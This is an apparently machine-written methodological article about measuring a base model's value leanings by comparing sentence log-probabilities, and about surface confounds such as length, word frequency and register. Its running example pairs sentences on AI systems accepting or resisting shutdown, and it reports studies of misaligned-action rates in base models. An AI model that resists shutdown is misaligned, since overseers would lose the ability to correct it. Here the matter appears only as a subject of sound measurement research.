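# Surface differences that distort likelihood comparisons between sentences expressing opposed values

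## Scoring paired sentences by likelihood, and seven features that can differ with the value

A language model assigns a probability to any string of text. To estimate which of two opposed values a model favours, researchers can therefore write a sentence expressing each and compare the sentences' probabilities. This takes little compute and works even on models that cannot hold a conversation. Its main weakness is that the two sentences usually differ in wording as well as in value, and every word affects the probability. A short sentence tends to get a higher probability than a long one, regardless of what either claims.

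Most of these models are base models, meaning language models trained only to predict text, before any training to follow instructions or hold a persona. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, an account of why AI assistants resemble human characters, describes this first phase, called pretraining, as learning to predict what comes next in a document such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation.

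Some evidence suggests that base models already have leanings worth measuring. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. When they added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the training text, the base model's rate of choosing a misaligned action fell from 45% to 9% on questions whose scenarios those documents covered. The difference persisted after further training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, ranked value words by the log-probability each model assigned them in response to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words about individual achievement ranked higher in the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B than in the pretrained Gemma 2 2B, while words about relationships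 ranked higher in Gemma.

### From tokens to a margin

A model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The sentence log-probability is the sum, over the tokens that actually occur, of the logs of these probabilities:

LP(s) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T−1)

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of sentence s, and the bar means "given". Suppose a sentence has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Their natural logs are −2.30, −0.69 and −1.61, which add up to −4.61, the log of the probabilities' product, 0.01. Since no probability exceeds 1, no term in the sum can be positive. Some authors flip the sign and call the result surprisal. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz,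 2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is", after which "Paris" has low surprisal and "Tokyo" has high surprisal.

The margin of a pair is the log-probability of the first sentence minus that of the second. If the first sentence accepts some value and the second rejects it, a positive margin means the accepting sentence is more probable. With natural logs, a margin of 2.3 means it is about ten times more probable.

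Researchers already compare the likelihoods of texts that express beliefs and values. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) scored six candidate replies to each situation by their average log-probability per token and counted the highest-scoring reply as the model's choice, without generating any text. *Histoires Morales* (2025) compared the likelihoods of moral and immoral actions in French and English stories.

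### Minimal pairs

Scoring paired sentences by likelihood comes from tests of grammar. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the property under test, for example "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the best-known English collection, has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 types of grammatical contrast. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. GPT-2, the best of the four models in the original study, passed 81.5% of pairs, compared with 88.6% for individual human raters.

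The templates behind BLiMP sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the effect. Warstadt and colleagues say probability can stand in for acceptability only if the pair controls for length and word choice, so they built pairs of equal length that differ in at most one vocabulary item. Some word counts still differ, because their vocabulary treats "visit" and "drop by" as one item each. These differences generally fall at random between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so they add noise without favouring either.

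A value pair cannot meet the condition as neatly, because its two sentences are meant to differ in their message (what they say). *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) shows that a difference in message by itself changes the probability.

### Why score a model instead of asking it

A base model asked which sentence it agrees with may not answer, because it only continues text, and a question in a document can precede an answer, another question or a change of subject. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, add that asking tests both a model's linguistic knowledge and its ability to report that knowledge. For example, a test of English agreement can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Quoting the phrase and asking which word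 should come next demands an extra skill. Across six models of that period, direct measurement generally did as well as asking or better. Hu and colleagues suggest in a thought experiment that a model trained without the word "grammatical" could have learned sentence structure just as well and still fail when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

*OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, similarly distinguishes a format that lists labelled options and scores the label from one that scores the text of each answer separately. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), smaller base models need separate scoring, while larger ones can use the labelled format. Tice and colleagues wanted their models to answer questions with two listed options, so they included a billion tokens of multiple-choice material in the last stage of base training.

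The case for scoring by likelihood is weaker for large base models than it was in 2023. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt the BLiMP contrasts with common, rare and very rare words, and tested models both by asking whether each sentence was acceptable and by comparing likelihoods. The small Gemma-4 E4B scored 52.9% when asked, which is near chance, and 77.3% by likelihood. Larger base models did better when asked. Qwen2.5 72B scored 85.9% when asked and 76.6% by likelihood, and Llama-3.1 70B scored 82.7% and 75.3%. At least on grammar, then, inability to answer is a good reason to use likelihood with small base models but a poor reason to use it with large ones. At every size, likelihood scoring still avoids the problem that a model's answer depends partly on how the question is worded.

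Instruction training can also distort likelihood scores. The instruction-trained Gemma-4 31B scored 58.9% by likelihood and 88.3% when asked. White and Arase suggest that the probability such a model assigns to a bare sentence may reflect expectations about dialogue format. Base models are better suited to this method.

### A loose pair and a tight pair

Consider the question of whether an AI system should let people turn it off. A researcher in a hurry might write this loose pair:

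- "An AI should respect its operators' decision to shut it down, even when it may disagree"
- "AI should fight shutdown"

A more careful researcher might write this tight pair:

- "AI systems should accept being shut down"
- "AI systems should resist being shut down"

Both pairs have the same value contrast, roughly acceptance of shutdown against opposition to it. The two sentences in the loose pair also differ in at least seven surface features, which are properties of wording other than the value under test. A surface feature is a confound when it differs along with the value and also changes the score. A rare word that appears in both sentences, for example, lowers both scores but is not a confound, because it does not differ between them.

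| Feature | Definition | In the loose pair | How it enters the sum | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens | Sixteen words against four | Each added token brings another term, which is zero or negative | Nearly always down |
| Word frequency | How often a word occurs in general text | "operators'" and "disagree" against "fight" | A rare word tends to have a low probability where it occurs | Down for rarer words, unless the context makes the word expected |
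| Sentiment | Positive or negative emotional tone | "respect" against "fight" | Through the probability of the emotive word and of the words after it | Either |
| Hedging | Wording that weakens or qualifies a claim | "even when it may disagree" against no qualification | Through extra tokens, or through a weaker word in place of a stronger one | Down if it adds words; either if it replaces one |
| Specificity | Detail about who, what and under which conditions | "its operators' decision" against no named party | Through extra tokens and less common combinations of words | Usually down, though a detail can make later words easier to predict |
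| Politeness | Signs of consideration for another party | Respect for a decision against a blunt refusal | Through the polite marker and the words it makes likely | Either |
| Register | Level of formality, and the kind of document the wording suggests | Policy prose against a headline or slogan | Through every token, because the opening words shape the later predictions | Either; depends on the training text and on any text before the sentence |

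Length has the most predictable effect. Adding a word to the end of a string can never raise its log-likelihood, because the new term in the sum is zero or negative. Inserting a word in the middle occasionally does raise it. For example, adding "to" to "decision shut it down" makes the phrase grammatical, and the log-probabilities of the later words can rise by more than "to" subtracts. Longer strings still usually score lower, and *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) warns that raw log-likelihood can favour short answer options for this reason.

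Differences in length can have a large effect. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) dropped the equal-length rule when they built the benchmark in *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese*. One of their models, with 160 million parameters, chose the grammatical sentence in 88.20% of pairs with equal token counts, 95.62% of pairs where the grammatical sentence was shorter, and only 60.77% where it was longer. The three groups contain different constructions, so length may not explain the whole gap. But the order reverses when the researchers average the score per token, which suggests that length is the main cause.

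Small differences in length may matter much less. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a multilingual grammar benchmark, compared items that drop a word from the ungrammatical sentence with items that replace the word with another of the same length, and concluded that the missing token did not distort the results of transformer models, the type in general use today. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) found no systematic link between a sentence's token count and whether a model gave it the higher probability. It also notes that changing the tokenization only changes how a sentence's log-probability is divided among its parts. Length matters more in the loose pair, where the shutdown-accepting sentence is twelve words longer than the other. If each extra word lowered the log-probability by two units, a figure chosen only for illustration, the extra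 words would lower that sentence's total by 24 units. For comparison, the average margin between a grammatical and an ungrammatical BLiMP sentence was 3.53 units across the seven base models that White and Arase tested.

The same study measured word frequency on the Zipf scale, where each point is a tenfold difference in frequency and a value of 3 means about one occurrence per million words. From the most common to the rarest vocabulary, log-probability fell by an average of 2.58 units per word, with a steady decline in every base model. The average margin between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences changed little, from 2.70 with common words to 2.62 with very rare ones. Most of the penalty for rarity cancelled because it applied to both sentences in each pair. In the loose value pair, "operators'" appears in only one sentence, so nothing offsets the penalty for its rarity.

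The table's directions for the other five features are inferred from the formula, not measured. A fixed direction is hard to defend. In the case of politeness, for example, "respect" may be quite expected in a policy document but out of place in an angry forum thread. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) tested whether more polite prompts steadily produce better responses and rejected the idea because the ordering varied with the language and the model. It measured response quality, not sentence likelihood, so it is at most an analogy.

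The seven features also overlap. The closing clause of the long sentence is a hedge, but it also adds five words and makes the register more formal. "Operators'" is both a specific detail and an uncommon word form. A researcher therefore cannot estimate seven separate penalties and subtract each from the margin, because the same token would count several times.

### What the tight pair removes and what it leaves

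Each sentence in the tight pair has seven words, with no hedge or extra detail, and the two are close to equal in register and politeness. Their token counts are probably equal too, but this needs checking for each model because, as Liu and colleagues point out, sentences with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens.

Only one word differs, which makes it possible to see exactly where the margin comes from. The opening "AI systems should" contributes identical terms to both sums and cancels. What remains, with acceptance as the first sentence, is:

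margin = [log p(accept | AI systems should) − log p(resist | AI systems should)] + [log p(being shut down | AI systems should accept) − log p(being shut down | AI systems should resist)]

The first bracket compares the two verbs before shutdown has been mentioned. The result depends partly on word frequency and partly on the other ways the sentence could continue. It could say that AI systems should accept feedback, corrections, or files in several formats, and all of these possibilities add to the probability of "accept" even though none concerns being turned off.

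The second bracket compares how well the rest of the sentence fits each verb. If "resist being shut down" is a stock phrase in writing about AI risk, a model will easily predict "being shut down" after "resist", even if its training text mostly treats such resistance as a danger.

The two brackets can have opposite signs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "accept" has a probability of 0.004 and "resist" 0.001, so the first bracket is +1.39. Suppose also that "being shut down" has a probability of 0.0005 after "accept" and 0.005 after "resist", so the second is −2.30. The margin is then −0.92, and the "resist" sentence scores higher even though "accept" was four times as likely as "resist". The value contrast may well contribute to both brackets, but the margin alone is not enough to determine how much of either it accounts for.

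The sentences also still differ somewhat in sentiment. "Resist" suggests a struggle, while "accept" is milder and can suggest resignation. Replacing the verbs with "allow" and "prevent" would change the tone, but the new verbs would also have different frequencies and appear in different stock phrases.

### Features that may belong to the value

So far the aim has been to make the two sentences alike in everything except the value they express. This makes sense for incidental features, which can change while the stance stays the same. Token count is the clearest example, because a sentence does not become more or less favourable to shutdown when a tokenizer splits one of its words in two.

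Other features can be constitutive, meaning that they are part of the value itself, as warmth is in a sentence about kindness. With all the warmth removed, the sentence may still describe helpful behaviour, but probably not kindness. Whether this causes a problem depends on the opposing sentence. Christian and colleagues found that the highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based reward models they studied included "Love", "Compassion" and "Harmony", while those for the Llama-based ones included "Freedom" and "Opportunity". All five words are pleasant, so a contrast between relationships and achievement can be roughly balanced for sentiment. Balancing kindness and cruelty in the same way would remove much of what makes them opposites.

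The loose shutdown pair has this difficulty too, though less obviously. "Even when it may disagree" adds length and a hedge ("may"), but it also extends the claim to cases in which the AI system thinks the shutdown is a mistake. An AI system that accepts shutdown only when it agrees holds a different and much weaker value. Similarly, "its operators'" adds detail but also specifies whose decision counts. Someone could consistently hold that an AI system should yield to its operators and resist a thief. The tight pair leaves out both conditions, so it controls surface differences better partly because it states the value less precisely.

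A researcher can check whether a feature is incidental by changing it alone and asking readers whether the sentence still takes the same position. If it does, the feature is incidental and the researcher should equalize it across the pair. If it doesn't, the researcher can either keep the feature and let it count towards the margin, or remove it and measure a narrower value. The answer can differ between values. Politeness is mostly incidental in a pair about shutdown, but it may be a large part of the value being measured in a pair about how to treat strangers.

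## Why subtraction isolates grammar but not values

The oddness of a BLiMP sentence lowers both scores in the pair about equally, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it. Hu and colleagues worked out the conditions for this, and pairs of sentences expressing opposed values don't meet the main condition.

### How a shared message cancels

Their account starts with a writer who has a message and puts it into words, usually following the rules of the language but occasionally making an error. The probability of a string s is then a sum over every message m the writer might have had in mind, and over whether the wording came out grammatical (g = 1) or not (g = 0):

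P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express the message m. P(g | m) is the probability that they word it with grammaticality g, which is either grammatical or ungrammatical, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that they then produce the string s.

A few assumptions make the sum manageable. Each message has exactly one grammatical wording, errors are rare (with a probability of about ε for any message), and an error usually produces a string close to the correct one. For a grammatical sentence, one term then dominates the sum, namely the case in which the writer meant the sentence's own message, m*, and made no error:

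P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) · P(m*)

An ungrammatical sentence s′ can arise only through an error, and most of its probability comes from messages whose correct wording is one error away. If P(near) is the total probability of those messages and K is the number of different errors a writer could make at that step, then:

P(s′) ≈ (ε / K) · P(near)

In a good minimal pair, P(near) stays in a steady proportion to P(m*). Hu and colleagues therefore treat the ratio P(near) / (K · P(m*)) as a constant, A, which gives:

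P(s′) ≈ ε · A · P(m*)

Both probabilities now contain P(m*), so it disappears when one log is subtracted from the other:

log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ log(1 − ε) − log ε − log A

Suppose ε is 0.01 and A is 0.1. If the message has a probability of one in a million, the probability of the grammatical sentence is just under one in a million, that of the ungrammatical sentence is one in a billion, and the margin is 6.9. If the message is a thousand times less likely, both sentences are too, and the margin is still 6.9.

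The cancellation fails when the two strings suggest different messages. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings formed by choosing "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". "The moon emerge" is one edit away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges", and people write about one moon far more often than about several. Most of its probability therefore comes from the one-moon message, and A is no longer constant. If ε / K is 0.001, the ungrammatical string becomes more probable than the grammatical one once the one-moon message is about a thousand times as probable as the message about several moons.

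Their second example compares "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". Only the first is grammatical, but sentences about an unnamed "he" are much more common than sentences about anyone called Cordelia. A model that gives the second a higher probability may still have learned the grammar correctly.

### The test on 280,000 pairs

If this account is right, the log-probabilities of paired sentences should be correlated, because both depend on P(m*), and the correlation should weaken as the two meanings move apart. Hu and colleagues tested both predictions on three English and two Chinese collections, which supply nearly all of the study's 280,000 pairs. They scored the sentences with a small and a larger base model in each language. They estimated the distance between meanings with a separate model that turns sentences into vectors and places similar meanings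 close together.

The log-probabilities correlated strongly within pairs in both languages, and the correlation generally weakened as the distance between the vectors grew.

The results for human judgments are more mixed. Hu and colleagues took existing ratings of sentences from a linguistics journal (English) and a syntax textbook (Chinese), and found that the difference in ratings within each pair correlated with the model's margin. In English the correlation was weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning, as the account predicts, but in Chinese there was no clear evidence of this. The Chinese set started with only 213 pairs, against 1,883 in English, and the English pairs had a wider spread of distances in meaning in the range where the weakening was clearest. Hu and colleagues also suggest that the Chinese vectors may represent meaning less well, or that Chinese speakers' judgments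 may reflect slightly different factors.

Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are harder to tell apart when they aren't compared in matched pairs. When the researchers pooled the English sentences, no score they tried, raw or adjusted, ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one more than 75% of the time. The same models scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of the matched pairs.

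These results support the use of minimal pairs in grammar, but similar results would be weak evidence for using value pairs. Paired sentences share most of their words, so their log-probabilities would probably correlate even if the account of messages were wrong. A correlation also ignores any constant difference between the two sides. If every sentence accepting shutdown scored exactly three units above its partner because it was more polite, the correlation would be perfect and every margin would be misleading. A constant difference is the effect a researcher hopes to find in a grammar test, but in a value test it could come from the value, the style or both.

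### What remains when the message is the difference

Hu and colleagues apply their equation only to grammar. The extension to values that follows keeps their assumption that a writer has a message and adds an assumption about what the message contains.

Both sentences in a value pair are grammatical, so each has a probability of about (1 − ε) · P(m). The factor (1 − ε) cancels, and the margin is log P(m₁) − log P(m₂). This margin depends entirely on message probability, which subtraction removes in the grammar test.

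This is partly what the researcher wants, because the value is part of the message, but the choice of wording is part of it too. To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues count "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as different messages, although both describe the same event. A polite and a blunt statement of the same value would likewise be two messages.

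It helps to split the message into a stance v, meaning the position the sentence takes on the value, and a style z, meaning its length, register, politeness and other surface features taken together. Since many sentences can express the same stance in the same style, a third factor is needed for the exact words, here called the realization. If a sentence fits only one stance and one style, then:

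P(s) = P(v) · P(z | v) · P(s | v, z)

The margin between two such sentences is a sum of three log ratios:

margin = log [P(v₁) / P(v₂)] + log [P(z₁ | v₁) / P(z₂ | v₂)] + log [P(s₁ | v₁, z₁) / P(s₂ | v₂, z₂)]

The first ratio gives the overall odds of the two stances, which the researcher probably wants to measure. The second gives the odds of the styles, and the third compares how likely each exact wording is, given its stance and style. When the styles don't match, the researcher cannot tell from a single margin how much each ratio contributed.

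The realization can matter even for short sentences. Suppose writers have twenty equally common ways to accept shutdown in a given style and only four to resist it. Each accepting sentence then gets a twentieth of its stance's probability and each resisting sentence gets a quarter, which lowers the margin by 1.6 units. Katz describes a similar problem, called surface form competition, in which variants such as "Paris" and "PARIS" split the probability of one answer.

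Now suppose the researcher matches the style perfectly and the realizations are equally likely. The third ratio drops out, but the second may not, because people with different stances may use a given style at different rates. By Bayes' rule, the first two ratios combine into:

margin = log [P(v₁ | z) / P(v₂ | z)]

This is the log odds of the two stances within one style. It is meaningful, and differences in length or politeness between the sentences don't distort it, but it can have the opposite sign in another style.

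Imagine 1,000 sentences about shutdown. Of 200 in policy prose, 180 accept shutdown and 20 resist it. Of 800 in forum posts, 200 accept it and 600 resist it. If the realizations are equally likely, the possible comparisons are:

| Accepting sentence | Resisting sentence | Counts | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy prose | Policy prose | 180 against 20 | +2.20 |
| Forum post | Forum post | 200 against 600 | −1.10 |
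| Policy prose | Forum post | 180 against 600 | −1.20 |
| Forum post | Policy prose | 200 against 20 | +2.30 |
| Both styles together | Both styles together | 380 against 620 | −0.49 |

Each matched comparison is correct for its own style, but the two favour opposite stances. Their average, +0.55, has the wrong sign for the whole collection because it weights policy prose and forum posts equally, even though forum posts are four times as common. A researcher who wants the overall odds needs to know how common each style is. Otherwise the result holds only for the style tested. The tight pair about shutdown, for example, opens with "AI systems should", so it probably measures the odds in something close to policy prose.

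Comparisons between matched sentences can also be noisy if the model seldom produces the style they share. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested sentence pairs that differ only in which word is emphasized. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Likelihood scoring beat chance in all seventeen models, but asking some of the larger ones to choose between the two sentences worked much better. Pasternak suggests that the likelihood comparison is noisy because models rarely emphasize words unprompted. Replacing the capitals and other standard markers with random symbols generally reduced accuracy more for likelihood scoring than for asking. The models were instruction-trained and the pairs had a correct answer, so the size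 of the effect may not carry over to values in base models. The result is still a reason to match sentences in a style the model would plausibly produce.

### Views that people write and views that people hold

Even a perfect measurement of how likely a stance is to be written is not enough to conclude what the model is disposed towards. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) models the probability of a text as a sum over the beliefs its writer might have. Each term multiplies the probability of those beliefs by the probability that someone who has them would write the text. The training data contain only the text, so a common sentence could reflect a common belief or a rarer one whose holders state it often. If 80 people each state their view once a year and 20 people each state the opposite view ten times a year, the minority view appears 200 times and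 the majority view 80.

Real differences in how much people write can be larger than that. Hughes (2019) reports in *A small group of prolific users* that 6% of US adults with public Twitter accounts wrote 73% of the tweets from US adults that mentioned national politics. The median user wrote none. In the prolific group, 55% described themselves as very liberal or very conservative, compared with 28% of users who did not tweet about politics. Twitter is only one source of text, and these figures don't show which side of a given question it over-represents. But they make it hard to assume that a view appears in text in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

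People also tend not to say what everyone already knows. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) calls this reporting bias and found it in large collections of text, which mention an object's colour less often when the object has one typical colour than when it comes in several. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that rare, newsworthy events appear so often in text that models may predict them as readily as ordinary ones. The same could happen with values, since almost nobody writes that it is wrong to push strangers down the stairs, but people write a great deal about contested positions.

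Larger models may partly correct for this. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. That helps less when a researcher scores a bare sentence than when the researcher asks a model what is typical, because a model can identify a claim as universally accepted and still correctly predict that few people will write it down.

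People also write sentences they don't believe. They quote opponents, write dialogue for villains and open essays with claims they intend to reject. "AI systems should resist being shut down" could be the first line of a manifesto or of an article arguing the opposite, and its log-probability reflects both uses.

Models can often recognize this difference when the context makes it clear. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave twelve models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". This is absurd as a sincere statement, but it makes sense if the speaker is reading the first half from a worksheet and then commenting on it. When the context changed from a statement to reading aloud, models judged that the sentence made sense 40 percentage points more often on average, or 53 points when they reasoned before answering. For ordinary control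 sentences, the increases were 15 and 6 points. A bare sentence has no such context, so its score cannot separate sincere uses from quotation.

Training a model on text that rejects a claim may still move the model towards believing it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents containing false facts and found that clear warnings that the documents were false weakened the resulting beliefs only when the facts were egregious. If the same is true of values, training on text that quotes a view to reject it could make a model more inclined towards that view, as well as making the quoted sentence more probable. This is a guess, because the experiment concerned factual claims.

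### Whether a base model's disposition is its distribution over text

A defender of likelihood scoring can reply that a person can hold a view without writing it down, but a base model only assigns probabilities to text. On this view, the model's disposition towards a value is its distribution over text, whatever the original authors believed.

Philosophy offers some support for this. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, the theory that to believe or desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. On versions of the theory that count only behaviour, a model has a leaning if it is disposed to produce suitable outputs across those circumstances.

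There is also evidence that base models reproduce the distribution of human writing and that this affects their answers. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) treats a base model as a mixture of many implicit authors. It found that base models gave human conversation about the same average probability per token as their own output, while instruction-trained versions strongly favoured their own. Its argument that such a model matches human writers also assumes that the training text is representative. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the political stances in training documents with those in models' answers. Across eight policy issues the correlation was 0.88, and most of the base models already showed it.

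A correlation over eight issues cannot establish the cause. The controlled experiment by Tice and colleagues, described earlier, establishes it for text about AI, but the effect was not simply proportional to the amount of text. Adding documents about misbehaving AI systems raised the rate of misaligned choices only from 45% to 51%, while a similar amount of text about well-behaved systems changed the rate much more. On questions about scenarios the added documents did not cover, the rate stayed at 40% after the documents about misbehaving systems were added.

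The reply is largely right, but it supports less than it seems to. If a disposition is a pattern across many circumstances, one margin samples very little of it, because it comes from one pair in one style, usually with no preceding text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows how much the other circumstances can matter. Andreas trained a small model on an artificial encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. One kind believed a first set of propositions, another a second set, and the third everything in both, including the contradictions. The trained model produced articles consistent with each kind about a third of the time. Its internal state after five tokens revealed the kind of author with 98% accuracy, and setting that state to the average for the first kind made the model produce that kind's propositions 89% of the time.

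A margin cannot reveal this model's view because the model has no single view. Andreas argues that a model trained on authors who disagree should not be expected to hold beliefs as a whole, and that beliefs belong only to the particular authors it represents in context. Tice and colleagues define a base model's "alignment prior" as the distribution of behaviours it draws from when conditioned to act as a particular persona. A pair of sentences about shutdown, presented without context, specifies no persona. It can show that the model is more likely to begin a text of a certain style with acceptance than with resistance, but that preference could reverse once the text introduces an AI assistant as the speaker.

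Some researchers would also count what a model represents internally as part of its disposition. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that prompting a model to play a historical figure changed what it said but had little effect on its internal representation of what is true. Some kinds of further training changed both. Their test concerned factual beliefs, and someone who defines dispositions strictly by behaviour could dismiss it, but it shows that a model's outputs can change without a matching change in its internal representations.

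*Are language models rational?* (2024) objects that a model's probabilities concern the next token, not the strength of a belief. It proposes starting from the probability of "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?", where p is the claim. This avoids penalizing a claim because people seldom write it. But it again relies on question answering, which small base models often cannot do reliably, and a "yes" in the middle of a document is still the answer of whichever speaker the model predicts will reply.

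## Audits of existing sentence pairs

Researchers can look for confounds in published sentence pairs without writing new ones. They measure a surface feature, such as length, and check whether results differ between pairs where it favours one side and pairs where it favours the other. Such an audit can show that scores vary with a feature, but usually not that the feature causes the variation, because sentences that differ in length tend to differ in other ways too.

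### Equal word counts, unequal token counts

Two sentences with the same number of words can have different token counts, because a tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries for GPT-2) and splits words outside it into pieces. Common words are usually a single token, while rarer ones often need two or more.

Ueda, Mita and colleagues (2024), in *Token-length Bias in Minimal-pair Paradigm Datasets*, give the example of "That ice vaporized" and "That ice resembles". Only the first is grammatical, because "resembles" needs an object. Both have three words, but the tokenizer splits "vaporized" into "vapor" and "ized". Including the full stop, the grammatical sentence has five tokens and the other has four. Their log-probabilities are −36.0 and −34.5 respectively, so the ungrammatical sentence scores 1.5 higher.

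The two pieces of "vaporized" lower the grammatical sentence's score by 15.1 units, while "resembles" lowers the ungrammatical sentence's score by 10.6, which puts the grammatical sentence 4.5 units behind. It regains 3.0 at the full stop, which is more probable after "vaporized" than after "resembles", which still needs an object. The model therefore penalized the error, but by less than the difference between the verbs.

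### Results by token count

Ueda and colleagues looked for this effect in BLiMP and two other collections. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs that crowdworkers wrote to test models for social stereotypes, and COMPS tests whether models attribute properties to the right things. In each collection, the researchers sorted the pairs into three groups by whether the target sentence (the one the test counts as a success) has fewer tokens than its partner, the same number, or more. Without a length effect, the target should score higher than its partner about equally often in all three groups.

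The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model gave the target sentence the higher score. In the stereotype part of CrowS-Pairs, the target is the more stereotypical sentence, so a high percentage indicates a preference for stereotypes.

| Model | Equal token counts | Target longer | Target shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 60.7% | 27.7% | 89.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 61.6% | 35.2% | 92.3% |
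| BERT base | 57.0% | 39.7% | 73.6% |
| ELECTRA base | 57.3% | 42.9% | 69.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 60.9% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa large | 67.3% | 65.0% | 69.8% |

With GPT-2's tokenizer, 997 pairs in CrowS-Pairs have equal token counts, 282 have a longer target and 229 have a shorter one. The percentages in the table are based on somewhat fewer pairs because they leave out the second part of the dataset, which is built from sentences that violate a stereotype. The pattern is the same in that part, where GPT-2 medium scored the target higher in 58.0% of equal pairs, 13.3% of pairs with a longer target and 85.0% of pairs with a shorter one.

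RoBERTa's results barely change. RoBERTa, BERT and ELECTRA are masked models, which fill in hidden tokens using the words on both sides. GPT-2 is the only model in the table that predicts text from left to right, as current base models do. The scoring method can't explain RoBERTa's stability, because Ueda and colleagues scored all three masked models the same way. They found that RoBERTa's scores fall less with each added token but could not say why. A researcher would therefore have to measure the length effect separately for each model.

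The effect of length also depends on the contrast being tested. For BLiMP sentences that leave out a verb's object, GPT-2 medium's accuracy was 59.0% with equal token counts, 15.2% when the grammatical sentence was longer and 82.3% when it was shorter. On one test of agreement between determiners and nouns (such as "this" against "these"), accuracy stayed at about 98% in all three groups. Length probably matters most when the contrast has only a small effect on the score. This seems to be true of stereotype pairs, since GPT-2's result was not far from 50% on pairs with equal token counts. It may also be true of many value pairs.

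All of these models date from 2020 or earlier. The closest recent repetition is the Chinese grammar benchmark by Liu and colleagues (2026), described earlier. It supports the direction of the effect, but it covers only grammar and a small model. The CrowS-Pairs percentages are therefore not a reliable estimate for today's large base models.

Reward models, which learn to score responses from human preferences, can have the opposite length bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that every reward model it analysed preferred the longer candidate on a set of utilitarianism pairs. The direction of the length effect therefore doesn't carry over to base models, but the method of analysis does. The study modelled each pair's outcome as a function of the difference in token count, then calculated the expected result at a difference of zero. The estimated accuracy at equal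 length was within three percentage points of the raw accuracy. This approach uses every pair, whereas keeping only pairs of equal length would discard a third of CrowS-Pairs.

### What changes along with length

The longer sentence in a CrowS-Pairs pair usually names a different group from its partner, so the two differ in more than length. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) note that the less stereotypical sentences often default to white people, Christians or Americans. They found "poor" replaced by "white" 18 times and "Jew" replaced by "white" 12 times. Since "white" is a very common word, the targets with extra tokens probably tend to contain rarer group names. The low figure of 27.7% could come from the number of tokens, the rarity of the names or the model's associations with particular groups.

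The third explanation is the least likely. Longer targets score lower in both parts of CrowS-Pairs, whether the original sentence demonstrates a stereotype or violates one, so the model's social associations would have to match token counts by coincidence in both. Rarity is harder to rule out, since it may explain both the low probability of "vaporized" and its split into several tokens.

The BLiMP results are better evidence about length because Ueda and colleagues compared sentences within each type of construction. The longer sentence still contains different words, however, so their attempts to correct the scores by formula and their new version of BLiMP with equal token counts are more direct evidence about the cause.

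If the sentence accepting shutdown gets the higher likelihood in 28% of the pairs where it is longer and 89% of those where it is shorter, the overall percentage depends heavily on how the pairs were worded. The cause of this difference matters less at first, but it becomes important when a researcher chooses a remedy, since equalizing token counts won't help much if the problem is rare words.

### Faults in the wording of stereotype pairs

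Four members of Blodgett's team read random samples of pairs from CrowS-Pairs and from StereoSet, a similar test in which the attribute usually changes and the group stays the same. The team estimated that 3% of CrowS-Pairs was free of the problems they had identified. For StereoSet, the estimate was 6% for tests that change a word within a sentence and 0% for tests that compare two possible next sentences.

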